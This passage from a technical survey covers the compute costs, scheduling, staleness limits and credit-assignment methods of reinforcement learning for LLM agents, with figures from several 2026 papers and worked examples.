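In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed these stages on 32 GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model that fixed software bugs. An average round took 366 seconds. Generating text took 54% of that, updating the model 23% and starting sandboxes 15%. Tool calls, scoring and other overheads took the rest. Everything except the update took about 77%, which is consistent with the finding in *ROSE* (2026) that rollouts take over 70% of synchronous training time. When some sandboxes failed to start properly, the average round took 513 seconds, and starting sandboxes took 78% of the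 rollout time. In production, such failures occurred about once every ten rounds.

Hardware reserved for scoring can be idle almost all the time. Gao and colleagues set aside four GPUs for a reward model and used only 7.4% of their capacity, because an episode needs a score only when it finishes. Sending weights also causes delays, which grow with the size of the model. For a 32-billion-parameter model, moving 61 GB to a separate group of generation machines would have delayed each round by 157 seconds. Sending most of the data while episodes were still running cut the wait to under 10 seconds.

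### Why each round needs new episodes

A developer could save most of this expense by generating one large set of episodes and updating the model on it many times. However, the basic update rule works only with episodes from the current policy:

update direction = average over the current policy's episodes of (advantage × direction that makes the episode more likely)

Suppose the model issues a refund before reading the shop's policy in 30% of its episodes, and an update reduces this to 5%. The model now rarely makes this mistake, but 30% of the episodes in the old data still show it, and few of them show what the model now does instead.

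Weighting each old episode by how much more or less likely it has become would correct the average in principle, but the weights can become extreme for long episodes. If the new model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 1% higher, the whole episode becomes 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely, and it would far outweigh the others in the batch. Practical methods therefore compare probabilities one token at a time and limit the result. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, ignored tokens whose probability had fallen by more than half or risen more than fivefold. Such limits prevent extreme updates, but they cannot supply the episodes that the new model would have produced.

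### How turns multiply the reading

To write each turn, the model needs the whole conversation up to that point. If every turn adds L tokens, the model processes L tokens for the first turn, 2L for the second, and so on up to turn T:

tokens without a cache = L + 2L + … + TL = L × T × (T + 1) / 2 ≈ L × T² / 2

tokens with a cache = L × T

The cache keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the model processes only the L new tokens at each turn. In an episode with 50 turns of 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 1.3 million tokens without a cache and 50,000 with one. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total without a cache and doubles it with one.

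Even with caching, the compute needed for an episode grows faster than its length because the model has to compare every new token with all the earlier ones. The cache also takes up GPU memory, even while the agent waits for a tool, and it becomes useless if the next turn goes to a different machine or the model's weights change. *WAR* (2026) identifies poor placement of requests as a cause of repeated processing in agent training, where histories often reach tens of thousands of tokens.

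Longer sequences slow generation much more than updating. *Libra* (2026) reports that increasing the sequence length from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens raised rollout time from 30 seconds to 2,850, a factor of 95, but raised update time only from 135 seconds to 527. The model has to generate tokens one after another, whereas it can process all the tokens of a finished episode together during an update.

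A budget based on the first few rounds may be too low, because agents often write more as training proceeds. In *Libra*'s example, the average sequence grew from about 2,500 tokens to 11,500. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), a coding agent's tool calls rose from 20 to 51 per episode during training. If turns stayed the same length, that increase would multiply the number of input tokens processed by 2.6 with a cache and by about 6.4 without one.

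### Waiting for the slowest episode

A synchronous round cannot end before its last episode:

round time = longest episode + scoring + update + weight transfer

Suppose 63 of the 64 episodes take three minutes and one takes 20. The episodes run for a total of 63 × 3 + 20 = 209 minutes, but the system reserves 64 slots for 20 minutes each, or 1,280 minutes in all, so only 16% of the reserved time is used. With eight episodes on each of eight GPUs, seven GPUs are idle for the last 17 minutes, while the eighth runs a single episode at a fraction of its normal throughput.

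Measured losses are smaller but still large. *TIDE* (2026) reports that idle and inefficient GPU time together made up 17% to 40% of the GPU-hours in each round, on database-query and mathematics tasks. Agents' longest episodes can be much further above the average. In a production run described by Gao and colleagues, the episode with the most turns had more than 40 times the average number. Chen and colleagues recorded one episode that lasted 7,500 seconds, just over two hours.

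Larger batches make a delay more likely. If each episode independently has a 5% chance of being very slow, the chance of at least one slow episode among N is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 34% for a group of eight and 96% for a round of 64. GRPO needs a complete group before it can compare scores, so even a system that trains on groups as they finish will often wait. *Pacemaker* (2026) describes hundreds of unfinished episodes occupying GPU memory while too few groups are complete to start an update.

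One remedy is to start more episodes than the update needs and stop the late ones. Gao and colleagues sped up rollouts by a factor of up to 1.62 this way. Their fastest setting started 432 episodes (36 groups of 12), 69% more than the baseline's 256 (32 groups of eight). The method therefore saves time more reliably than money. In one run, Chen and colleagues had to discard 60% of the episodes they started.

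Stopping slow episodes can also change what the agent learns. An agent that checks the refund policy carefully takes longer than one that guesses, so if the system always drops the longest episodes, the agent trains on fewer examples of careful work. *TAILROLL* (2026) tests a cautious version that can end the fourth episode of a group once the other three have finished, and leaves the unfinished text out of the update. Ending at most 5% of episodes per round shortened rollouts by 25% on one mathematics benchmark without lowering the measured reward. Raising the limit to 10% reduced the reward and made rollouts 9% longer than with no stopping, but the experiment did not isolate the reasons.

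### Tasks that give no signal

Even a round without delays can produce episodes of no use for training, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose scores are all the same. For a pass-or-fail task with pass rate p and G independent attempts, the chance of a useful group is

chance of mixed results = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With groups of eight, this gives:

| Pass rate | Chance of mixed results | Episodes run per useful group |
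|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 54 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 70% | 94% | 8.5 |
| 95% | 34% | 24 |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks to have a minimum pass rate of about 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A success also shows that the task is possible. But a task with a 2% pass rate takes about 54 episodes to produce one useful group. One interviewee preferred a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because tasks the model can't solve at first can become learnable later.

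One interviewee suggested discarding tasks at a pass rate of about 70%. At that rate, 94% of groups still have mixed results, so lost signal is a weak reason to discard them. A better reason is to free compute for harder tasks.

Preference-based training may not avoid this waste, even though a reward model's scores are seldom exactly equal. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a group of two equally good replies that score 0.701 and 0.699 gets advantages of +1 and −1, just as a perfect reply and a useless one would. Wei and colleagues warn that this division can give too much weight to uninformative groups when scores are continuous, and they omitted it in their experiments on simulated control tasks. A developer who uses a reward model should therefore check how much its scores vary among about equally good episodes.

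In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much computing is wasted when models learn to call tools. Up to 80% of prompts gave no training signal, many of them because the model already answered correctly every time. Updating the model also wasted computing, taking three to five times as much as generating the responses.

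That ratio is the reverse of what Gao and colleagues found, because the training differed. Liu and colleagues split each conversation into separate examples and had the model write only the next response to a recorded history. Each response was short, but the update had to process the long history before it. Training an agent on whole episodes with live tools will usually take more compute for generation than for updates.

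Liu and colleagues reduced each kind of waste with a simple rule:

- They skipped a prompt if every response to it had been correct in the previous one or two passes through the data. Once a model had solved a prompt every time, the chance that it would do so again in the next pass was above 80% for single-turn tasks and above 90% for multi-turn tasks during most of training.
- They generated the usual number of responses but updated the model on only some of them, chosen to make the scores as different as possible. If six of eight responses succeed and two fail, for example, the system can train on two of each and roughly halve the cost of the update.

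Together, these rules let training reach comparable accuracy 1.7 times as fast on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times as fast on multi-turn tasks. On the multi-turn part of the BFCL benchmark, rewriting the model's instructions raised accuracy from 22.7% to 37.2%, and reinforcement learning added only another 2.2 points. Trying better instructions before training takes almost no data or compute.

Another approach is to vary the number of attempts by task. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) points out that a fixed group of eight attempts can be too small for a hard task and needlessly large for an easy one. Liu and colleagues note that such methods reduce the number of training rounds but make each round longer.

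### Keeping the hardware busy

The stages of an episode need different hardware, so a system can run stages of different episodes at the same time. While the sandbox for one episode starts, the GPUs can generate turns for another and a CPU can score a third.

*ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moves the generation and scoring of episodes out of the training program into a separate service. The training program sends a task over the network and gets back a trajectory with its score. The service uses one pool of workers to start sandboxes, another to run agents and a third to score the results, so the developer can add scoring workers if the tests are slow without changing the other pools. If GRPO discards a group for lack of signal, the service starts replacement tasks immediately and carries unfinished ones into the next round.

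*SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also divides episodes into three stages, but focuses on the order in which jobs enter them. Each stage has a queue with a maximum length, which stops a burst of new sandboxes from overloading the CPUs. This kept GPU use at around 90% with 512 episodes on 16 GPUs. A simpler scheduler that ran each episode from start to finish left the GPUs idle whenever they had to wait for sandboxes or tests.

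RollArt also matches work to different types of GPU. Reading a long history requires a lot of calculation, whereas the speed of writing tokens one at a time depends more on how fast the GPU fetches data from memory. Gao and colleagues compared two H800 GPUs, which calculate faster, with six H20s, which have faster memory and cost about the same in total. On a game with 20 to 100 turns, the H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time. On mathematics tasks with fewer than five turns and long reasoning, the H20s took 49% to 79% of the H800s' time. An agent that makes many short tool calls therefore suits different hardware from a model that reasons at length before answering.

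| System | Change | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL Agent | Balances tasks across model servers | 48% more tasks per second |
| ProRL Agent | Runs shell commands faster | 28% more tasks per second |
| ProRL Agent | Stops jobs that the update no longer needs | 23% more tasks per second |
| SkyRL-Agent | Overlaps the three stages of an episode | 1.55 times as fast |
| RollArt | Matches hardware to each stage and overlaps rollouts with updates | Rounds 1.31 to 2.05 times as fast |

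The rows are not independent, so a developer cannot multiply the gains together. Zhang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the finished system, which doesn't show how much the separate service contributed. They also say in one place that the load balancer counts the tasks in progress on each server, and in another that it counts all the tasks assigned since the server joined. Only the first method would differ much from the equal split they used for comparison.

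Cao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model at less than half the cost of earlier models with similar results. They also gave the agent a better tool for searching code, so scheduling accounts for only part of that saving.

RollArt is 2.05 times as fast as a synchronous system and 1.31 times as fast as AReaL, which also overlaps generation and training. Its mixture of GPUs costs about 83% as much per hour as the all-H800 hardware used for comparison, so its GPU cost per round is about 60% lower than the synchronous system's and 37% lower than AReaL's. The developer needs access to both types of GPU to get the full benefit.

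Gao and colleagues also moved the reward model to a shared computing service that charges for use. Rollout time fell from 158 to 77 seconds, but the move also freed four GPUs, which doubled the number generating episodes and could alone explain the faster rollouts. The move saves money because it no longer reserves GPUs for a reward model that rarely runs.

### Updating while episodes are still running

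Overlapping the stages of generation still leaves the training GPUs idle until a batch is ready. Asynchronous training lets them update the model on finished episodes while other episodes continue. RollArt briefly pauses generation when new weights arrive, loads them, and resumes the unfinished episodes. Because the cache was computed with the old weights, the model has to process each resumed episode's history again.

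This removes the wait for the slowest episode, but it cannot fix a mismatch in speed between generation and training. In one run, Chen and colleagues used 192 GPUs for generation and 64 for training. The training GPUs could process 2.75 episodes per second but received only 1.95 usable ones, so they waited about 30% of the time. In another run, each side had 128 GPUs, but the tasks were easier, and the agent solved 55% of the problems on every attempt. The system discarded those groups of attempts, which left the training GPUs waiting 74% of the time.

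Asynchronous training also brings back the problem of old data. Staleness is the number of updates between the model version that produced an episode and the version that trains on it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides it into updates that happen while an episode is running and updates that happen while the finished episode waits in the training queue. If the system updates the model every three minutes, about six updates happen during a 20-minute episode, before it joins the queue. A strict limit on staleness would discard that episode, so long tasks could again disappear from the training data.

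For agents with side effects, the state of the sandbox can also be stale. Suppose an old version of the customer-service model issues the wrong refund, then new weights arrive mid-conversation and the new version has to finish it. The final score then penalises or rewards the new version partly for a refund it did not choose. Chen and colleagues suspect that half-edited files left by earlier versions contributed to the low success rate in one of their coding runs, but they did not test this separately.

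Too much staleness can make training collapse, meaning the reward suddenly drops and does not recover. In *GAC* (2026), synchronous training stayed stable, while runs with a staleness of 8, 16 and 32 collapsed after about 220, 150 and 130 steps.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, found that the limit depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They trained models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems and varied the number of updates between weight transfers:

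| Updates between transfers | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Collapsed | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Stable |
| 32 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |

Stability depends roughly on the product of the learning rate and the number of updates between transfers. Runs were stable when this product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate. If the model then needs twice as many updates to learn the same amount, a system that is 1.5 times as fast per round will take longer overall. A developer whose learning rate is already well below the limit can double the interval without this slowdown.

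A run may look healthy for many updates before it collapses. In the unstable runs by Song and colleagues, lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse proportionally, from 64 updates at 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 320 at 1 × 10⁻⁷, and the reward often improved before the collapse. At each learning rate, the length of the interval did not affect when the collapse came, but in *GAC* greater staleness made it come sooner. Developers should determine the safe limit by testing their own model for as long as the planned training.

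Published agent systems set quite different limits on how old an episode can be. In RollArt, Gao and colleagues allow an episode to be one model version old. Raising the limit made rounds at most 1.22 times faster, and a limit of two slowed progress late in training. Wei and colleagues allowed four versions, and Chen and colleagues allowed up to 16. Song and colleagues used plain GRPO with no correction for old data, so their numerical boundary does not apply directly to systems that make such a correction. The small gains from a higher limit in RollArt are a good reason to start with a limit of one and raise it only if the GPUs are still waiting.

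### What PPO and GRPO each pay for

PPO needs extra memory and computing for its value model. GRPO has no value model, but it needs several episodes of each task, where PPO can use one.

A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, or 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter policy. PPO also trains a value model, which GRPO omits, and one the same size as the policy adds another 128 GB. Both methods keep a frozen copy of the starting model, which takes about 16 GB. The total is 272 GB for PPO and 144 GB for GRPO, before counting the memory needed to process episodes. *RC-GRPO* (2026) and *What Broke & Why* (2026) also put the saving from dropping the value model at about half.

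For agents, that saving applies to a small part of the hardware. The production run by Gao and colleagues used five generation GPUs for every training GPU. If a value model doubled the number of training GPUs, the total would rise by 17%, from six to seven. A method with a value model could easily offset this increase if it needed many fewer episodes.

Wei and colleagues tested this trade-off with a 4-billion-parameter agent that worked on command-line tasks for up to 64 turns. Each run had 200 updates. PPO with 128 episodes per update matched GRPO with 512, using about 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. It also needed 25,600 episodes instead of 102,400, which would reduce sandbox use, which the GPU-hours don't include. With 2,048 episodes per update, the methods performed about equally well, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less GPU time.

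They explain the change with a formula for how closely an update points in the best direction:

expected accuracy of direction ≈ c / √(1 + ν / B)

B is the number of episodes in the update, ν measures the random noise in the estimate, and c is the accuracy with unlimited episodes. A value model can reduce the noise, but its errors can lower c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 128 episodes, PPO's accuracy is 0.36 and GRPO's is 0.18. With 8,192 episodes, PPO's is 0.78 and GRPO's is 0.82, because more episodes reduce the noise but don't correct consistent errors in PPO's value model.

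Longer episodes favour PPO because they increase the noise. GRPO gives every action in an episode the same advantage, while PPO's value model can distinguish between actions. In a simulated running task, GRPO's ν rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from five steps to 200. A developer who lengthens the agent's tasks may therefore need more episodes per update as well as more compute per episode.

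The evidence for agents comes from one training run per setting, with a single small model, so the exact crossover is uncertain. PPO also had help that may be unavailable elsewhere, because Wei and colleagues first trained its value model for 250 updates of 64 episodes and gave it each task's hidden tests and target state. Even if those 16,000 episodes were all new, PPO used well under half as many episodes in total as GRPO at the smaller batch sizes. But when the reward is a judgement of tone or restraint, there may be no hidden answer to give the value model, so its predictions could be less accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that inaccurate value predictions can push the policy in the wrong direction, especially early in training.

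## Working out which actions deserve credit

GRPO turns a single score per episode into an update for every token the agent wrote. If two of eight attempts at the kettle case pass the database check, the average score is 0.25, as in the earlier example of four episodes sharing a database, so each success again gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

In one of the six failures, the agent might find the right order, read the refund policy, ask the customer to confirm, and then enter the wrong amount. All four turns get −0.58, so training discourages the three good ones as much as the mistake. In a success, a pointless second lookup gets the same +1.73 as the refund.

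Much of this unfairness cancels out over many episodes. If the agent looks up the order in all eight attempts, the advantages for that action add up to zero (2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58). If it asks for confirmation in both successes and three of the failures, they add up to +1.73. The signal is therefore right on average, but the average only becomes reliable after many episodes.

Longer tasks need more episodes. Suppose asking for confirmation raises the success rate from 25% to 30%. You need about 160 episodes with the question and 160 without it before that difference equals its standard error. If a task has twice as many decisions and each matters half as much, the difference shrinks to 2.5 points and you need about 620 episodes of each kind, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of episodes. In real tasks some decisions matter more than others, as a refund matters more than a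 lookup, but the simulated running task described earlier shows the same tendency.

### The price of replaying every turn

The most direct way to measure what a turn contributed is to restart the episode from that point several times and count the successes:

credit = success rate after the turn − success rate before it

Running eight continuations from each turn of a 20-turn trajectory produces 160 continuations. Each lasts half an episode on average, so together they are equivalent to about 80 full episodes. At the $1.50 per live episode assumed earlier for replay, that costs $120 per trajectory, about three times as much as the most thorough human annotation described earlier.

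A round of 512 rollouts would need about 41,000 extra episodes. Each continuation must also start from the environment as it stood at that turn, so the method is practical only with fast snapshots. Restoring a sandbox 160 times takes 38 minutes of machine time with the slowest method Dong and colleagues measured, and 0.3 seconds with DeltaBox.

Eight continuations per turn still give only a rough estimate of the success rate. When that rate is near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 25 points. Reducing the error in the difference to 10 points takes 50 continuations per turn, or about 500 episodes per trajectory.

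An action's credit has to be the change in the success rate, not the rate itself. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, 2025) prove that an agent trained to maximise these changes has the same best policy as one trained on the original reward, whichever policy runs the continuations. They also prove that using the rate itself can produce a worse policy. The kettle case shows one way this can happen. If the agent already has a 90% chance of success, rewarding the rate gives it 0.9 for every unnecessary lookup, whereas rewarding the change gives it nothing.

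### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng and colleagues' GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation) gets a similar comparison from episodes that the system has already run:

1. The training system searches all the attempts at a task for turns at which the agents saw exactly the same observation.
2. For each of those turns, it adds up the rewards that the episode earned from there on, counting later rewards for less.
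3. It subtracts the average for that observation and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a step advantage.
4. It adds the step advantage, times a fixed weight, to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

Suppose four of the eight agents reach the same order page. Two ask for confirmation and succeed, and two issue the refund immediately and fail. Without discounting later rewards, asking for confirmation has a step advantage of +1 and issuing the refund immediately has one of −1. The comparison leaves out episodes that went wrong before reaching the page, which removes some of the noise.

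With pass-or-fail scores, however, a failed episode earns zero from every turn, so even a sensible turn gets a step advantage of at most zero, and −0.58 from the rest of the formula.

GiGPO works well where agents often encounter the same state. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the success rate from 77.6% to 90.8% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps. On WebShop, a simulated online shop with up to 15 steps, the rate rose from 66.1% to between 72.8% and 75.2%, depending on GiGPO's settings. The method needs no extra episodes or model calls.

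Matches are rarer in open-ended work. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on long research questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard questions about a fixed collection of web pages, GiGPO scored below plain GRPO, with 27.7% against 30.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 33.0% against 36.4% for a 30-billion one. In *ProCAP*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with G2PO, which also merges identical observations. On AppWorld, where agents work across simulated apps, G2PO lowered task completion from 49.4% to 40.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 61.7% to 56.9% for a 9-billion one.

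Side effects also make credit harder to assign, because two agents can see the same page even though their earlier actions had different effects elsewhere. For example, one agent may have already emailed the customer to promise a replacement. If the order page doesn't show that email, GiGPO compares the two agents' next actions as if they had started from the same state.

### Judging actions in hindsight

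Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, avoid the need for matching states. In their method, HCAPO, the model rereads a finished episode with the successful outcome added to its prompt, and the system records how probable each action now looks. It then calculates

ratio = hindsight probability of the action / average hindsight probability in the episode

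step value = ratio × discounted reward

If the average probability is 0.6, a confirmation question with a probability of 0.9 gets a ratio of 1.5 and a second lookup with a probability of 0.3 gets 0.5. The system standardises the step values across the group and adds them to the GRPO advantage. It ignores negative hindsight credit in successful episodes, so an action that helped a little doesn't count as harmful.

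HCAPO's ratio simplifies the one in the theory behind the method, which divides an action's probability in hindsight by its probability beforehand. HCAPO instead divides by the average over the episode's other actions, so a routine action that the model would have predicted anyway can earn a high ratio without having caused the success. The ratio also does nothing for failed episodes, because any ratio times a reward of zero is zero.

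HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model. Both results are far above GRPO's, but they don't clearly improve on GiGPO, whose best published WebShop figure is higher. Tan and colleagues copied their baseline figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods.

The extra scoring took about 8.3% of training time, since the model only processes existing text. On WebShop, the trained agents finished in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. If rollout time falls in proportion to the number of steps, the shorter episodes could offset the time spent on scoring.

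### Measuring progress towards a known answer

TRACE can give positive credit to a good turn in a failed episode. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates how probable the known correct answer is, given everything the agent has read so far. Tao and colleagues define the remaining gap as the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus 0.1, and the credit as

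credit = ln(gap before the call / gap after the call)

A search that cuts the gap from 4 to 2 earns +0.69. A repeated search that leaves the gap at 2 earns nothing, and a misleading page that widens it to 3 earns −0.41. The total is ln(4/3), or about 0.29. It depends only on the first and last gaps, so the agent cannot raise it with unnecessary searches.

A search often returns only a list of links, and the useful evidence appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages the credit over the current call and the next two, giving less weight to later ones. The averaging removes the exact protection against unnecessary searches. The final advantage is the outcome advantage plus 0.2 times the turn credit.

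On BrowseComp-Plus, the smaller model scored 35.6% with TRACE and 30.0% with GRPO, while the larger model scored 42.6% and 36.4%. TRACE also improved both models' results on three tests that use the live web. Tao and colleagues trained every method on the same data with the same tools, which makes their baselines more convincing than copied ones. The result was sensitive to settings, though, and spreading credit over too many later calls lowered the smaller model's score to 28.9%, below plain GRPO.

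The added compute is one scoring pass with the frozen model. If the software processes the shared text only once, the pass costs about as much as running a reward model, or a quarter of a cent for a 50,000-token trajectory at the prices used earlier.

Tao and colleagues tested TRACE only on questions with short, known answers, and they doubt that it would carry over directly to tasks such as changing code across several files. TRACE also measures the information the agent has gathered rather than the effects of its actions. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the frozen model may still predict the correct refund easily, so the mistake would barely lower the credit for that turn.

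### Mixing episode and step credit

GiGPO gives every turn the same mixture of episode and step credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, which varies the mixture:

advantage = (1 − λ) × episode advantage + λ × step advantage

λ = 0.5 + 0.25 × surprise, up to a maximum of 1

Surprise measures how improbable the agent's response was, relative to the average response in that episode. An average response has a surprise of 1 and gets 75% of its credit from the step comparison, and a response with a surprise of 2 gets all of its credit that way. The step comparison counts for more as surprise rises because a surprising response may reflect a real choice, while an unsurprising one was probably the only sensible response.

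For the agents that issued the refund at once, the episode advantage is −0.58 and the step advantage for the refund turn is −1. At average surprise, GACA gives that turn an advantage of −0.89. On a page that only failed episodes reached, every step advantage is zero, so a turn there gets −0.14 instead of the full episode advantage of −0.58.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GACA succeeded on 96.9% of tasks, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the surprise values among an episode's turns lowered GACA's success rate to 88.5%, which suggests that it matters which turns get the step credit. The extra calculation takes 0.09 seconds in an update of about 372 seconds.

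GACA solved only about five more of the 128 test tasks than a fixed mixture did. Part of that gain may be luck, because GACA's developers trained one model of each size and reported results for the best version they tested during training.

Their control experiment also casts doubt on comparisons between papers. Their model reached 85.9% with episode credit alone, while the published GRPO result for the same model and benchmark is 72.8%. Longer training, the choice of version and other settings can evidently make as much difference as a new credit method.

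| Method | Test | Episode credit only | With the method | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | ALFWorld, 7 billion parameters | 77.6% | 90.8% | Matching identical observations |
| HCAPO | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 91.4% | 8.3% of training time |
| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus, 4 billion | 30.0% | 35.6% | One pass with a frozen model |
| GACA | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 85.9% | 96.9% | 0.09 seconds per update |

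### Judges, citations and hints

When a task has neither matching states nor a short answer, a judge can assess each turn. ProCAP asks the judge whether the turn made progress, used known information properly and respected the task's requirements. Good use of information alone earns +0.3, while progress earns +0.5, with or without good use of information. Breaking a core requirement sets the credit to −0.9 whatever else the turn achieved. For example, a correct refund made without the confirmation that the shop's policy requires would get −0.9, even though the final database is right.

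ProCAP subtracts the group's average credit from each turn's credit and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. Turns can still receive different credit when all eight attempts in a group succeed or all eight fail, so the agent can still learn from that group. Averaged over three benchmarks, ProCAP scored 50.4% with the smaller model and 65.1% with the larger, against 46.3% and 55.2% for GRPO. How judgements are turned into credit seems to matter as much as having them. TRIAGE, which gives each turn a single role such as "exploration" or "regression", used the same judge and scored 44.5% and 59.7%, which is worse than GRPO with the smaller model.

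Zhong and colleagues ran 128 episodes per update. If each episode has 30 turns and the judge reads 6,000 tokens per turn, an update needs 3,840 judge calls and 23 million tokens, which cost $23 at $1 per million tokens. The judge's labels agreed with another AI system's on 74.2% of judgements, so a fair amount of the credit probably goes to the wrong turns.

The agent can also identify its own important turns. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent cite the turns that supplied key evidence when it summarizes a history that has become too long. Training increases the advantage of cited turns in successful episodes. To stop the agent from citing everything, it removes this bonus if failed episodes cited a matching turn. The method beat the strongest alternatives on BrowseComp-Plus by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter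 model. The test had only 83 questions, so the leads equal about seven and five questions.

Cursor used textual hints in training Composer 2.5, a later version of its coding agent. A hint can correct a single turn without a new episode. For example, if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a list of available tools just before that turn, recalculates the model's probabilities, and trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the list. Each hint requires an extra pass over the text up to that point, and a person or a program has to find the bad turn and write the right hint.

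### When turn rewards make an agent worse

Developers can also write turn rewards by hand, which is cheap but risky. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents on τ-bench's airline tasks. A call that exactly matched the reference solution earned 1.0, and a partial match earned at least 0.5. Any call that only read information earned 0.3, and any other change to the database earned 0.1. Errors and repeated calls lost a little. These values look reasonable, but the results on τ²-Bench were poor:

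| Training | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Outcome rewards, GRPO | Not reported | 54.0% |
| Outcome rewards, MT-GRPO | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Hand-set turn rewards | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Calibrated turn rewards | 66.7% | 69.5% |

MT-GRPO is a version of GRPO that standardises rewards separately at each turn. The larger model scored 14 points lower when trained with the hand-set rewards than with outcome rewards, and lower than it had before training.

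One problem was that read-only calls were equally common in episodes that passed and episodes that failed, because every agent has to look things up. On its own, the 0.3 reward gave these calls an average advantage of +0.05, but adding the outcome advantage lowered it to −0.65, so training discouraged the lookups it was supposed to encourage. Database changes that didn't match the reference also earned a reward, even though 98.5% of them occurred in failed episodes.

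However, Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the 14-point gap to a lower learning rate in the run with turn rewards, 25% to updates spent on uninformative turns, and 5% to advantages that pointed the wrong way. By that account, the reward design accounts for about four of the 14 points. Outcome rewards also led to 54% in a run with GRPO and 68% in one with MT-GRPO, so the training set-up alone can produce a gap of 14 points.

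Their remedy is to check the rewards against data before relying on them:

1. Run the agent and sort its turns into types, such as exact matches, read-only calls and errors. Modecrua and colleagues used 5,952 episodes.
2. Measure how strongly each type goes with success.
3. Set each reward in proportion to that correlation, or to zero if the correlation is negligible.
4. Calculate the final advantages and check that each type gets the intended sign.
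5. Repeat until no type has the wrong sign, which took two or three rounds.

Calibration cut the reward for read-only calls to zero and changed the reward for unmatched database changes to −0.1. A better comparison of arguments also removed 23.5% of false matches with the reference solution.

The calibrated rewards beat outcome rewards by 2.1 points with the smaller model and 1.5 with the larger. Each test consisted of 200 episodes, so 1.5 points is a difference of three episodes, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence that calibration prevents harm is stronger than the evidence that turn rewards are worth adding. The check requires little more than the time to do it, because it uses episodes that the developer has already run.

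### How much harder outcome labels are in theory

These experiments leave open whether one label per episode is a real handicap or whether current algorithms use it badly. Jia and colleagues show that outcome labels need not be much harder to learn from. They fit a reward to every step so that the rewards in each episode add up to its known total. They then hand the data, with the fitted rewards filled in, to any algorithm that expects step labels. The extra error is roughly

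error ∝ √(H³ × C / n)

Here n is the number of labelled episodes, H is the number of steps in each, and C measures how well the data cover the behaviour of the policies that training might produce. The total reward is at most 1.

Fitting a reward to episode totals also constrains the rewards for individual steps, provided that the data contain enough combinations of steps. In a single episode, a fitted reward could be badly wrong at individual steps and still give the right total, for example by overrating the lookup and underrating the refund by the same amount. But different episodes reach the same state by different routes and leave it in different ways, so an error before that state would have to cancel out against every continuation, which it can't do.

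Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate the price of compressing an episode into one number. They let each step earn up to 1, so that an episode can earn up to H, and prove that the number of episodes grows as

episodes ∝ H⁴ × C / ε²

where ε is the allowed shortfall in total reward. The bound has one more factor of H than the equivalent result for step labels. No algorithm can avoid it, because Ren and Xie construct tasks that need that many episodes even though every action has a predictable effect and the agent only ever chooses between two. If the developer measures the shortfall as a share of the maximum reward, the requirement grows with H², so doubling the episode's length quadruples it.

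Both papers extend their guarantees to preference pairs under the Bradley-Terry model. Ren and Xie's guarantee keeps the same dependence on length and coverage, apart from constants that depend on the preference model. In Jia and colleagues' version, those constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards, which is the problem described earlier for comparisons that one side nearly always wins.

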